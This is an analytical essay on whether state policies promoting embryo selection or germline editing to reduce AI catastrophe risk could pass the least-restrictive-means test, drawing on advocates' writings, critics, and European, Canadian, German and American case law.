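# Reproductive Enhancement, AI Risk and the Least Restrictive Means Test

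## The argument that enhancement is unnecessary

Reproductive enhancement is the use of embryo selection, germline editing or related methods to raise a future child's expected abilities. Most of the technology grew out of fertility medicine and the prevention of inherited disease, but a small group of writers, researchers and donors wants to use it to raise intelligence because they think more intelligent people could help prevent an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI.

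A government that took up this idea could end up limiting people's choices about having children. Courts and public health ethicists would then ask, as they do of any limit on a right, whether a milder measure would work as well. To reduce AI risk, governments could instead impose a binding halt or slowdown on the development of more capable AI (a pause), control the chips and data centres it needs (compute governance), pay for more safety research, or recruit more researchers from people already alive. If one of these would work as well, enhancement is unnecessary in the legal sense, even if it is attractive on other grounds.

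### The two technologies

In embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose which embryo to implant based on genetic scores that predict a trait. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and a company calculates the score by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. The process does not alter the DNA. The American company Nucleus already sells parents a comparison of their embryos by estimated IQ, though outside organisations question the accuracy of its estimates, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026).

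Germline editing makes heritable changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for the work. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States prohibit editing for reproduction, as Abby Vesoulis reported in Mother Jones (2026). Companies in the field mostly talk about disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes one of them, Origin Genomics of New York, which hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

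### Why abler people might lower the risk

The case for enhancement starts from a pessimistic view of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as intended. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Mother Jones reported that he came to think neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether advanced AI will arrive too soon for enhancement to help, he attributes the difficulty to a shortage of creative, careful thinking, which more money does not fix. If more people were capable of such thinking, the problem might become solvable.

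An obvious reply is that the same people could build dangerous AI faster. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), accepts this but argues that extra intelligence should help AI safety more than it helps raw AI power. He reasons roughly that most ways of building a very powerful AI turn out badly. Someone who only wants the AI to be powerful can work by trial and error, because a failed attempt leaves everyone alive to try again, but someone who wants it to be safe may get only one attempt, because the first failure could kill everyone. Theory and foresight therefore matter more for safety than for power. He adds that abler AI developers might see the danger sooner and stop, though he concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

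*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes much the same asymmetry but draws a more cautious conclusion, that enhanced people would probably speed up both kinds of work and the net effect "might" be good. This caution seems right. The asymmetry is inferred from the structure of the two problems, not from evidence about which one very able people would choose to work on, and many very able people now choose to build AI.

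Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose judgement Benson-Tilsen lists among his own reasons, emphasises instead how researchers fool themselves. He and Nate Soares discuss this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists could not tell knowing how to make gold from merely feeling that they knew. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people working on alignment are in a similar position, but that a false belief in success could now be fatal. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to catch their own rationalisations, until they expected an idea to work only when it did.

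Why not give the problem to an AI instead? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that its makers would have no way to check its proposals. Enhanced humans would at least have human brains and roughly human motives. (They do concede that a group of engineered geniuses might try to seize power, and they want such a group to work inside well-designed institutions.)

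Even these people could fail to solve alignment, but Benson-Tilsen suggests they might find another way to avoid disaster. They could work out how to sustain a stronger ban on advanced AI, improve how societies make decisions, or bring about enough material progress that fewer people want to gamble on AI. He treats a pause as a top priority in its own right, and then asks in the *FAQ*, "But what is a pause for?" He answers that it provides time, which somebody has to use to find a solution that ends the risk instead of postponing it.

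### Supporters and opponents

Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to promote what he calls reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. The best-known technical manifesto is *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by GeneSmith and kman, two pseudonymous writers on the web forum LessWrong. It presents a generation of gene-edited children as a backup plan in case alignment fails. GeneSmith and kman think the technology would become the most important in the world in perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of futures, those in which advanced AI takes a long time to develop or is delayed by disaster or war.

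Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar case in a 2023 essay, writing that everyone's life depends on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians can learn to control AI. Their company, Bootstrap Bio, has since closed for lack of money. Malcolm Collins, an early investor in the company who campaigns for higher birth rates, told Mother Jones that humanity is finished unless human cognitive abilities improve significantly.

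Peter Thiel, Brian Armstrong, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin have all backed genetic optimisation startups, but this does not by itself show that they accept the argument about AI. Preventive, an embryo-editing company that Altman and Armstrong fund, says that it is not trying to produce brilliant babies. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technologies at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she would not take such companies at their word. But some clients do want to create smarter humans who will make AI safe, according to what Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, told the Wall Street Journal. He called this "a long-term eugenics program", and The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ* repeated the phrase.

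Supporters also disagree about how much to expect from enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies shut down first and present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try afterwards. A developer of gene-editing methods, commenting on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, thought that alignment would most likely be solved by "smart people working on it NOW". The commenter worried that a pause might come when nobody had a plan for using it.

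Some of the opposition is scientific. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that getting clever children by choosing among embryos is "pretty impossible" at present. If she is right, embryo selection in its current form can do little to reduce AI risk, though her remark does not address the larger changes that editing embryos might one day allow.

Other critics object to the goal itself. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, called the Silicon Valley plan to combine embryo screening, editing and artificial wombs "very troubling" and described it as an attempt to mass-produce enhanced people, in remarks published in the group's newsletter (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). The philosopher Émile Torres accepts that AI ventures are dangerous but still rejects the enhancers' ideals as eugenics, according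 to the Center's summary of an October 2025 essay.

Benson-Tilsen met a more practical objection when he took his proposal to effective altruists, who look for the most efficient ways of doing good. In the comments on his post *New cause area*, one person wanted the movement to condemn every form of eugenics. Another thought it would be easier to make progress by working on alignment directly than by raising cleverer people who might work on it later. A third pointed out that a charity that removes lead from children's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the lead programme but replied that humanity specifically needs more people of very high ability.

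He also wants a "motivational firewall" between his hopes for humanity and what anyone asks of parents, so that nobody can use a benefit to the species to justify pressing people into reproductive choices. The leading advocate of enhancement as a defense against AI risk therefore rejects coercion. The argument that follows concerns a government that applies such pressure, or that limits reproductive choice in some less obvious way.

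### The argument in premises

Such a government would be offering an emergency justification, meaning it would claim that a danger is grave enough to justify limiting a right that would otherwise prevail. Many courts, including the Supreme Court of Canada and the constitutional courts of Germany and South Africa, assess limits on rights with a four-step proportionality analysis.

- **Legitimate aim.** The government must be pursuing a goal that can justify limiting a right at all. Preventing human extinction would surely qualify.
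- **Suitability.** The measure must actually advance that goal.
- **Necessity.** No other available measure may achieve the goal as well while limiting the right less. Lawyers also call this the least restrictive means test.
- **Balancing.** The benefit of the measure must outweigh the harm to the right.

A measure that fails any step fails altogether. The case against enhancement can therefore rest on necessity alone, and it can grant that AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes. None of the critics above states it in full, but their objections and the legal test together yield this:

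1. A policy that limits a reproductive right in order to avert an AI catastrophe is justified only if no milder measure would work as well.
2. The enhancement policy limits such a right.
3. Pauses, compute governance, research funding or recruitment would reduce the risk at least as much.
4. These alternatives limit rights less.

Therefore the enhancement policy is not justified.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if the same alternative satisfies both premise 3 and premise 4. Suppose a worldwide pause would reduce the risk as much as enhancement but require very intrusive inspections, while recruitment would restrict nobody's rights but reduce the risk less. Each premise would then be true of a different measure, and the argument would still fail because no single measure would be both as effective as enhancement and less restrictive. A package of measures could serve as the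 alternative if the package as a whole satisfied both premises.

The conclusion applies only to policies that limit a right and that the government justifies by citing AI. It doesn't cover parents who use embryo selection to spare a child a disease, or a company that sells them the service.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating a necessity test. They write that the ethical problems of engineering geniuses have to be weighed against the deaths of everyone, "if no other solutions seem similarly promising". This condition compares solutions by their chances of success but not by their effects on rights. A government could meet it and still fail the legal test if an equally promising measure intruded less on people's lives.

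Whether the alternatives cost less than enhancement is a different question from whether enhancement is necessary. They may be cheaper, though *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that significant progress on enhancement would cost only tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But a cheaper policy can be more restrictive. A town worried about crime at night can impose a curfew, which costs little but confines everyone, or pay for street lighting and patrols, which cost more but confine nobody. Similarly, a cheap AI policy could restrict rights that an expensive one would leave alone.

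The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 2 comes first because the test applies only when a policy limits a reproductive right, and a ban, a subsidy and a mandate differ greatly in how much they limit one. Premise 1 is a claim about law and ethics. It depends on what courts mean by "as well" and "available", and on how governments treated milder options when they invoked emergencies to control reproduction.

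Applying premise 3 requires estimates of how much enhancement could lower the risk and how long enhanced children would take to contribute. Pauses and compute limits can then be compared with enhancement on both counts, followed by research funding, recruitment and non-reproductive ways of raising ability. Premise 4 has to be checked for each of these measures, and the claim about cost belongs with the spending programmes. Premise 3 also assumes that these measures compete with enhancement. That assumption is treated separately, since Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares all regard a halt to AI development as the way to give enhancement time to work.

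## Which enhancement policies limit a reproductive right

Premise 2 refers to "the enhancement policy", but a government could promote enhancement in at least six ways, and most of them would leave parents free to do as they liked. It could:

- permit embryo selection for intelligence, as the United States in effect does now;
- lift a ban on germline editing;
- fund research into either technology;
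- subsidise parents who want to use it;
- make a benefit, such as a tax allowance, conditional on using it;
- compel people to use it.

If the state forced a couple to undergo IVF, they could easily show that it had limited their rights, but it is hard to see who could show this if the state only funded a genetics laboratory.

### The intervention ladder

Public health officials face a similar sorting problem with vaccines, sugar taxes and quarantines. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, devised an "intervention ladder" to help them. It ranks measures by how far they interfere with personal choice, and the higher a measure stands, the stronger the justification it needs. The ethicist Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, adapted the ladder to infectious disease, with hygiene campaigns near the bottom and compulsory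 isolation of patients at the top. Enhancement policies would fall on its rungs roughly like this, starting from the bottom:

| Rung | Enhancement policy | Effect on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave embryo selection unregulated | None |
| Provide information | Publish reliable figures on what genetic scores predict | They know more |
| Enable choice | Lift a ban on editing, or fund research to make it safe | They gain an option, now or later |
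| Change the default | Have IVF clinics report intelligence scores unless parents decline | They must act to avoid it |
| Offer incentives | Pay for IVF and embryo selection | One option becomes cheaper |
| Impose disincentives | Withhold a tax allowance from parents who conceive without selection | Refusing costs money |
| Restrict choice | Forbid clinics to implant embryos below a certain score | They lose some options |
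| Eliminate choice | Require every parent to use selection or editing | They have no choice left |

Premise 2 is clearly true of the two policies at the top of the ladder and clearly false of the three at the bottom. Whether it is true of the policies in between depends on their details. For example, a default is mild if people can decline by ticking a box on a form, but much less mild if a doctor has to approve the refusal.

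It is harder to say whether financial incentives limit a reproductive right. If a government covers the cost of embryo selection, a couple who decline are no worse off than before. If it also pays a bonus of a year's wages, a poor couple may feel that they can't refuse. Byskov makes this point about fines for missing medical check-ups, which legally leave people free to stay away but may give someone with little money no real choice. A benefit that parents receive only if they use selection likewise puts the most pressure on those who most need it.

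It also matters what people had to begin with. Suppose one government gives $5,000 to parents who use embryo selection, and another takes an existing $5,000 allowance away from parents who do not. In both countries, parents who use selection end up with $5,000 more than those who do not, but the withdrawal counts as more restrictive on the ladder because it leaves parents who refuse selection poorer than they were. Parents would have a better case against the withdrawal, though its success would still depend on whether the court treated a financial penalty as a limit on the right.

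A commenter on *New cause area* suggested a charity that gives away cognitive enhancement on condition that parents also accept a "moral" upgrade for the child, such as greater empathy. The commenter called this a "soft requirement" and admitted that it raised the question of who defines moral improvement. A private charity could probably attach such a condition without limiting anyone's legal rights. If a government did so, parents who could not afford enhancement themselves would have to accept the state's idea of good character to get help.

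### Counting options or weighing freedoms

The ladder ranks measures by how much choice they leave. Byskov calls this a quantitative reading of "least restrictive". On this reading, more options are better than fewer, whatever they are, and pressure to pick one counts as a loss. He prefers a qualitative reading, on which the least restrictive measure is the one that leaves the most valuable freedoms intact. In his example, the freedom to care for one's children matters more than the freedom to choose between two equally effective brands of washing liquid. A law that interfered with parental care would therefore be worse than a law that removed many more products from supermarkets.

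This reading draws on the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which measures freedom by what people are really able to do and be. A woman who can't afford a ticket is not free to travel in this sense, even if nobody is stopping her.

The quantitative and qualitative readings rank a subsidy differently. Suppose a couple want IVF with embryo selection but can't afford it, and the government could either send them a leaflet about it or pay for it. On the quantitative reading, as Byskov describes it, paying is more restrictive because it steers the couple towards one choice. On the qualitative reading, paying looks better because it lets the couple do something they value, while the leaflet only describes a service they can't buy. Byskov uses the parallel case of subsidised vaccination for people who couldn't otherwise pay for it.

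His label "quantitative" covers two different ideas here. If freedom is measured by counting options, the subsidy increases it by adding one. The subsidy reduces freedom only if influencing a choice is itself a loss of freedom. The disagreement over subsidies is therefore more about whether paying people interferes with them than about quantity and quality.

Suppose one law forbids clinics to report forty cosmetic traits, such as eye colour, and another removes only the option to refuse embryo scoring. The first law removes more options, but most people would surely mind the second more, because it gives the state a part in deciding which child they have. For reproduction, at least, Byskov's qualitative reading seems closer to what people care about.

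The weakness of the qualitative reading is that someone has to decide which freedoms are valuable. Byskov thinks that a universal list would be short, covering things like healthcare, nutrition and housing, and that the value of other freedoms depends on circumstances. Supporters of enhancement think that choosing a child's likely intelligence is obviously a valuable freedom, while many of their opponents think nobody should have it. The qualitative reading can't settle this disagreement. Courts face much the same question when they decide what a reproductive right includes.

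### When the ban needs justifying

If the reproductive right includes choosing a child's genes, a ban on enhancement eliminates a protected choice, and the government has to show that no less restrictive policy would achieve its goal.

A state has many milder options, such as licensing clinics one by one, approving only edits that have passed safety trials, or allowing editing only for serious disease. Britain took a similar approach in 2015, when Parliament permitted mitochondrial replacement, which combines the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor so that the mother does not pass on a mitochondrial disease. In 2020, an international commission that included the American and British science academies proposed limiting the first uses of germline editing, once it was reliable, to severe single-gene diseases in couples with no good alternative. A World Health Organization committee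 suggested a public registry of trials.

European institutions have so far preferred a ban. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on human rights and medicine. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. The treaty binds the 30 states that have ratified it. Article 13 does not cover embryo selection, which changes no DNA.

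The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023) recommends keeping the ban on pregnancies with edited embryos "even if and when the technology is considered safe and effective enough". The recommendation does not bind governments, but it shows that the Assembly has concerns beyond safety. Schennach (2023), the Austrian politician who drafted it, gave the reasons in a report with the same title. He argued that heritable changes are irreversible, that their effects might take generations to appear, and that future people can't consent to them. He also argued that treating disease would open the way to enhancement, that parents might feel pressured to accept editing, and that unequal access would widen existing inequalities. He cited a survey published in 2020 of 96 countries with relevant policies, of which 75 prohibited using edited embryos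 to start a pregnancy and none explicitly permitted it.

Whether licensing would serve as well as this ban depends on the ban's aim. A strict licensing system might protect children from botched edits nearly as well, but it could not ensure that the human genome is passed on unaltered, because every licensed edit would alter it. A government could make almost any ban look necessary by defining its aim as the absence of what it bans, so a court would need to ask why an unaltered genome matters.

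Schennach argues against the compromise of allowing only medical edits. He writes that people disagree about which diseases count as severe, and about whether treatment should bring a patient's lungs, for example, up to the average or to the best possible level. He expects commercial and military interests to widen the range of permitted edits. He also cites two researchers who think advocates of nuclear editing are copying the campaign that won approval for mitochondrial replacement. He is predicting that legal limits will loosen over time, but this has not yet happened in Britain, which has permitted mitochondrial replacement for more than ten years and still prohibits editing embryos for reproduction.

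He also rejects the starting point, writing that there is no "right to a child", and still less a right to a genetically related one. If that is correct, a ban on editing limits no right, and the government doesn't have to look for milder alternatives.

### What the European Court has decided

The European Court of Human Rights has recognized broader rights for parents than Schennach does. It hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private and family life. *The European Court of Human Rights and the Emergence of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Spaander, 2022) reviews its rulings on assisted reproduction. The Court has accepted that Article 8 covers the decision to become a genetic parent through IVF, artificial insemination, donated eggs or sperm, and the genetic testing of embryos. But it leaves states wide discretion on moral questions on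 which European countries disagree.

In *Evans v. United Kingdom*, a woman wanted to use embryos she had created with a former partner, who had withdrawn his consent. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the British law that required his consent. In *Dickson v. United Kingdom*, a prisoner and his wife asked for artificial insemination, which was their only realistic hope of having a child together. The Court ruled for them because the policy's requirements were so strict that officials never really weighed the couple's interests.

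In *S.H. and others v. Austria*, the Court allowed Austria to ban egg donation and the use of donated sperm in IVF. Austria had argued that people might use these techniques to select children. The Court found this caution understandable and noted that couples could still seek treatment abroad, but criticised Austria for not keeping up with changes in science and society. In *Costa and Pavan v. Italy*, the Court ruled against Italy, which forbade a couple who carried cystic fibrosis to test their embryos for the disease but allowed the woman to end a pregnancy if the fetus had it. The Court found these rules inconsistent.

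In these rulings, the Court checked whether officials had weighed the interests at stake and whether a country's rules were coherent, but it did not require states to always choose the mildest possible law. A state that bans germline editing would probably have to pass the same checks and explain how its ban prevents the abuse it fears.

Spaander concludes that Article 8 could cover editing to avoid an inherited disease but would not cover enhancement, because the parents in *Costa and Pavan* wanted a child without a disease that they carried. That outcome seems likely, but the case offers little support for it, since the couple asked about cystic fibrosis and the judges had no reason to address intelligence. A couple who already need IVF might argue that choosing among their embryos is part of the decision to become parents, whatever their reason for preferring one. Even if the Court agreed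 that Article 8 applied, a government could still cite the risk of eugenics to justify limiting the right, as Austria did.

A law that forced parents to use the technology would be much easier to challenge. The Court treats personal autonomy as part of Article 8, and compulsory selection would override that autonomy in a way that a refusal to offer selection does not. Parents could therefore have a strong right to refuse enhancement but little or no right to obtain it.

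### The American vacuum

American law gives even less guidance. In *The Future of Family Planning Is Here. Is the Constitution Ready?*, the Harvard law professor Cohen counts only three Supreme Court decisions that mention IVF, and none of them develops the constitutional law on it. Lawyers have therefore relied on older cases about sterilisation and contraception, the last of them from 1972, nine years before the first American IVF birth. Those cases are about not having children, or about the state preventing people from having them, and are far from establishing a right to use new technology.

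*Would You Like Blue Eyes with That?*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, argued that the Supreme Court's protections of procreation and of parents' authority over their children together give parents a fundamental right to modify embryos. The right would cover at least edits that restore health, and possibly enhancement. On this view, the Court would likely have to strike down state laws that limited access.

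The argument predates *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and it is weaker now. *Where Does Life Begin?*, an article on the decision's consequences for assisted reproduction, recounts that the Court held that the Constitution does not implicitly protect abortion because such a right is not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Embryo editing has no such history. A lawyer could describe the right more broadly, as a right to have and raise children, but would then have to persuade the judges that this right includes editing. According to Stanford Law School's *Reproductive Due Process*, legal debate since *Dobbs* has largely been about whether the Constitution still protects reproductive autonomy as such.

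Cohen describes three ways the Court might fill the gap. It could protect only the kinds of assisted reproduction with a long American history, such as artificial insemination. It could protect people who can't otherwise reproduce, starting with the medically infertile. Or it could take a "liberationist" view and protect technologies that extend what human reproduction can do, for example by letting two women both be genetic parents of a child. The first two approaches wouldn't help a fertile couple who want a cleverer child, and even the liberationist examples concern who can become a parent more than what the child will be like.

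Cohen points out that all three approaches concern freedom from government restrictions. None would oblige the government to pay for anything, so a state that declined to fund enhancement research would not limit a constitutional right. But a condition in federal spending law already stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for some new reproductive techniques, including mitochondrial replacement. Cohen writes that he does not know whether Congress may block such techniques altogether.

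### Can free choice threaten rights?

The argument so far has assumed that voluntary enhancement does not harm anyone's rights, but many critics dispute this. Some philosophers defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "liberal" eugenics, which, unlike authoritarian eugenics, is based on parents' free choice and a plurality of values. The critics reply that enhancement also affects people other than the parents.

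The child is the most obvious other person affected. One commenter on *New cause area* pointed out that people can now blame only chance for their traits, whereas an enhanced child could blame its parents, and so could a child whose parents had declined to enhance it while everyone else did. Benson-Tilsen answered that he would accept this drawback for his own future children, and that the objection would apply to any new advantage that parents might give or withhold. This is a fair answer about blame, but it doesn't address safety. A bad edit could injure someone for life and pass to that person's descendants. That danger is a strong reason for trials and licensing, but a weaker one for banning edits that have proved safe.

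It is unclear whether the child's own rights could make premise 2 true of a voluntary policy. The European Court has avoided saying when life begins for the purposes of the right to life, and in *Evans* it accepted that the embryos in question had no such right under British law. Spaander hypothesises that the Court might protect an edited embryo if it came to regard enhancement as dehumanising, but existing rulings are almost no guide to when that would happen.

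Schennach expects that only some people would have access to editing and that this would entrench their advantages. A government could subsidise access, but the intervention ladder ranks subsidies as more restrictive than permitting enhancement for those who can pay. Byskov's complaint that the ladder ranks policies only by their effect on liberty seems justified here, since it leaves out equality.

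Social pressure is a harder case because it can make a choice less free without any change in the law. If most families in a town used selection, a couple who refused might worry that their child would fall behind at school. Benson-Tilsen himself worries about "soft eugenics", for example in a racist society where parents feel pressed to have lighter-skinned children. Constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, so pressure from neighbours would not normally make premise 2 true. Premise 2 would be more plausible if the state had built up the pressure through subsidies, defaults and publicity campaigns.

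These objections are serious, and a government might restrict enhancement because of them. But premise 2 requires that permitting enhancement limits someone's reproductive right, and most of the objections do not show that it does. An opponent could rewrite the premise to be about the interests of children or of poorer families, but would then need to say which right protects those interests and how the government's policy limits it.

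### Genomic liberty

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen argues that parents have a right against the state to choose their children's genomes freely. He compares it to the American right of free speech, which is strong but has exceptions, and warns that he knows "next to nothing about law and public policy".

His exceptions are fairly broad. A state could prohibit choices that are clearly very unsafe, that remove a core part of human nature such as empathy, or that would put other people in extreme danger, for example because the child would very likely become a violent psychopath. It could forbid people to use someone's DNA without consent. It could also step in if parents were severely incapable of judgement, or if a choice would leave the child permanently unable to communicate what its life was like. This last exception matters to him because he expects society to learn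 from what enhanced children say when they grow up. The principle doesn't protect any particular method, so a state could also ban an editing technique that proved dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen singles out some liberties within the general right for stronger protection. Under "altruistic liberty", parents may choose genes that they reasonably expect to help a child contribute to the wellbeing of others, for instance through scientific discovery. A couple who feared an AI catastrophe could select an embryo hoping to raise an alignment researcher. Under "non-intervention liberty", parents have a very strong right not to use the technology at all, so the government could not make that couple's neighbours do the same. He believes that parents have a moral reason to have children who will benefit others, but he rejects making this a legal duty.

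Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether the state may require parents to prevent a condition that would leave their child unable ever to communicate that it was suffering. He suggests that perhaps even here there should be no exception to genomic liberty. Another gap matters more for an emergency. Genomic liberty protects parents, so it does not cover a government that produces enhanced children itself. Benson-Tilsen says that international bodies may restrict such programmes as much as they like, but genomic liberty alone would not forbid them.

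His "motivational firewall" also affects how he argues in public. In the comments on *New cause area* he writes that he wants to be open about the AI motive, but also wants the public case to persuade people who don't believe in AI risk, by resting on healthier children and parents' freedom to choose. He calls this "reprogenetics for its own sake, for the sake of X-risk reduction", where "X-risk" means existential risk. In *The principle of genomic liberty* he calls state compulsion a "straightforward egregious violation". He also opposes paying certain types of people to have children, or not to.

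He therefore needs no emergency justification, because the policies he wants (permission, research and wide access) mostly leave parents' rights alone. A government would need one if it accepted his view of AI but went further than he does and penalised or compelled parents who refuse enhancement.

One commenter feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their populations and that democracies would then feel forced to make some enhancements mandatory to compete. Benson-Tilsen replied that dictators could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing, but that as far as he knew none did. He added that the temptation would presumably grow as the technology became more effective.

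## What the necessity test requires

Courts in many countries accept some version of premise 1, the rule that a limit on a right is justified only if no milder measure would work as well. They disagree about how closely the milder measure must match the original's effectiveness, and a government defending compulsory embryo selection could pass or fail the test depending on which standard the court applies.

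### The wording and the reasoning behind it

Bilchitz's *Necessity and proportionality* (2014) compares three courts' versions of the test. Germany's Constitutional Court, ruling on cannabis in 1994, held that a law is necessary if the legislature could not have chosen an equally effective means that infringed rights less or not at all. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court required a law to impair a right "as little as possible". Israel's Supreme Court asks a government to use the least injurious means that can achieve its objective. Only the German version specifies how effective the alternative has to be, and that question has turned out to be the hardest part of the test.

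The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that the necessity test follows from what rights are. He distinguishes rules, such as speed limits, which a driver either obeys or breaks, from principles, such as freedom of expression, which a state can respect to a greater or lesser degree. He thinks the state must realise each principle as far as the facts and competing principles allow, so he calls principles "optimisation requirements".

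Suppose reproductive freedom conflicts with the state's duty to protect lives, and measures A and B would protect lives equally well, but B restricts reproductive freedom less. If the government chooses A, people have less reproductive freedom than they could have had, and nobody is any safer. The government has therefore failed to realise reproductive freedom as far as possible, so it may not choose A. More generally, a measure is unnecessary whenever an available alternative is at least as effective and restricts rights less.

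This is hard to dispute, but it covers only cases where B protects as many people as A. If B restricts much less but protects slightly fewer people, the derivation doesn't determine which to choose, because moving from A to B gives up some protection. Alexy leaves such trade-offs to balancing. Comparing enhancement with a pause would almost certainly involve one, since two such different policies are unlikely to reduce the risk by exactly the same amount.

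Bilchitz also objects to the language of optimisation because respect for a right, unlike profit, has no unit of measurement. This objection seems weaker than he suggests, since the two inequalities need only a ranking. Most people can tell that a forced medical procedure is more restrictive than a leaflet without quantifying either. Ranking becomes difficult when the measures are similarly restrictive, or when they limit the rights of different people.

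### Which alternatives count as possible

Bilchitz divides the test into four parts. A court has to identify the possible alternatives, ask how well each serves the aim, ask how much each limits rights, and then compare the results.

He starts with what "possible" means. If every imaginable measure counted as a possible alternative, hardly any law would pass the test. Physical possibility is also too broad a standard, since a city could physically replace its buses with overhead cable cars but could not sensibly afford to. He settles on practical feasibility but warns against reading it too narrowly, because a government can always say that an alternative is too expensive or too unpopular. If the majority's hostility made an option infeasible, minorities would lose the protection that rights are supposed to give them.

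His example of a court handling this well is *S v. Williams* (1995), in which South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down whipping as a punishment for young offenders. The state argued that the country lacked the staff and facilities for other sentences. The judges accepted that they had to consider existing resources, and found that community service and supervision were available. But they added that the state ought to make resources available, so the shortage did not by itself justify whipping.

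A worldwide pause raises a difficulty that *Williams* did not, because it needs the agreement of other states. A government can fund alignment research or restrict data centres on its own territory without that agreement. If other states refused, a court might reasonably accept this as a reason to call the pause infeasible. It should be less willing to call the pause infeasible because domestic AI companies would object, or because the government had never tried to negotiate.

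### How well the alternative has to work

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends the strict reading. In *Necessity*, a chapter of his book on proportionality, Barak (2012) pictures a legislator climbing a flight of steps, starting with the mildest measure and stopping at the first that achieves the purpose. A law fails the test only if a milder alternative would advance that purpose equally. Bilchitz quotes a still stronger passage from the book, which says the alternative should differ from the law only in limiting the right less. If the alternative works slightly worse or costs the state more, the law passes the necessity test, and the complaint is considered at the balancing stage.

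The moderate reading takes its wording from a Canadian dispute about driving licences. Alberta had let religious objectors hold licences without a photograph, but withdrew this exemption in 2003 to build a complete database of drivers' faces. Software would search it to detect anyone applying for a licence in someone else's name. The Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony, a rural Christian community, believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to pose willingly for a photograph. They asked for licences without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes".

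In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada said that an alternative need not achieve the government's aim to exactly the same extent as the law, only "in a real and substantial manner". By four votes to three, however, the court upheld the rule requiring photographs on driver's licences. The majority reasoned that a criminal could take the identity of a driver whose face was missing from the database and produce a forged licence that nobody could check.

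The colony had answered that few people would ask for an exemption, so the extra risk would be small. Chief Justice McLachlin replied that this conceded some increase in risk and therefore did not help at the necessity stage. Her reasoning is very close to the strict test she had rejected a few paragraphs earlier. If an alternative may work a little less well, the court needs to examine how much less well it would work. The judgment's wording supports the moderate reading more than its result does.

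A German case about sweets shows how the choice of reading can affect the result. A 1975 rule banned foods that shoppers might mistake for chocolate and certain other products. An association that fought unfair competition used it to seek an injunction against a company making Easter and Christmas sweets, mainly from puffed rice with cocoa powder, according to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, a summary for law students. In 1980 the Constitutional Court held that the ban was unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well.

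A label would probably protect shoppers less well than a ban, because some shoppers don't read labels and some can't, while nobody can buy a banned product by mistake. On the strict reading, the ban should therefore have passed the necessity test, and the company should have had to challenge the ban at the balancing stage. On the moderate reading, the ban fails the necessity test because a clear label gives shoppers real and substantial protection and burdens the company much less. Bilchitz concludes that the German judges must have relaxed their own standard, and he notes that Alexy, who approves of the result, describes labels and bans as serving consumers "broadly equally well".

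Barak also approves of the result, and describes the label as "equal in efficiency" to the ban. His position is consistent only if he ignores the shoppers a label would fail to help, or if the law aimed to give people a fair chance to avoid mistakes rather than prevent every mistake. Either way, Barak, the leading defender of the strict reading, applies it less literally than his definition suggests.

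### How the government describes its aim

Whether a label works as well as a ban depends on what the law is for, and the *Hutterian Brethren* judges split over a similar point. Justice Abella, dissenting, thought that a few hundred Hutterites could add very little to the risk of identity theft in Alberta, since more than 700,000 people there had no driving licence and so were not in the database anyway. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada answered that Alberta was trying to protect the integrity of the licensing system and so minimise the identity theft associated with licences, rather than eliminate all identity theft. Given that aim, every missing photograph is a gap in the system, however many people have no licence.

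McLachlin had warned against stating a government's aim so precisely that no alternative could satisfy it. An aim of *minimising* a risk comes close to this, because an alternative that reduces the risk slightly less than the government's measure has not minimised it. A government that promised to "minimise the chance of AI catastrophe" could reject alternatives on the same ground.

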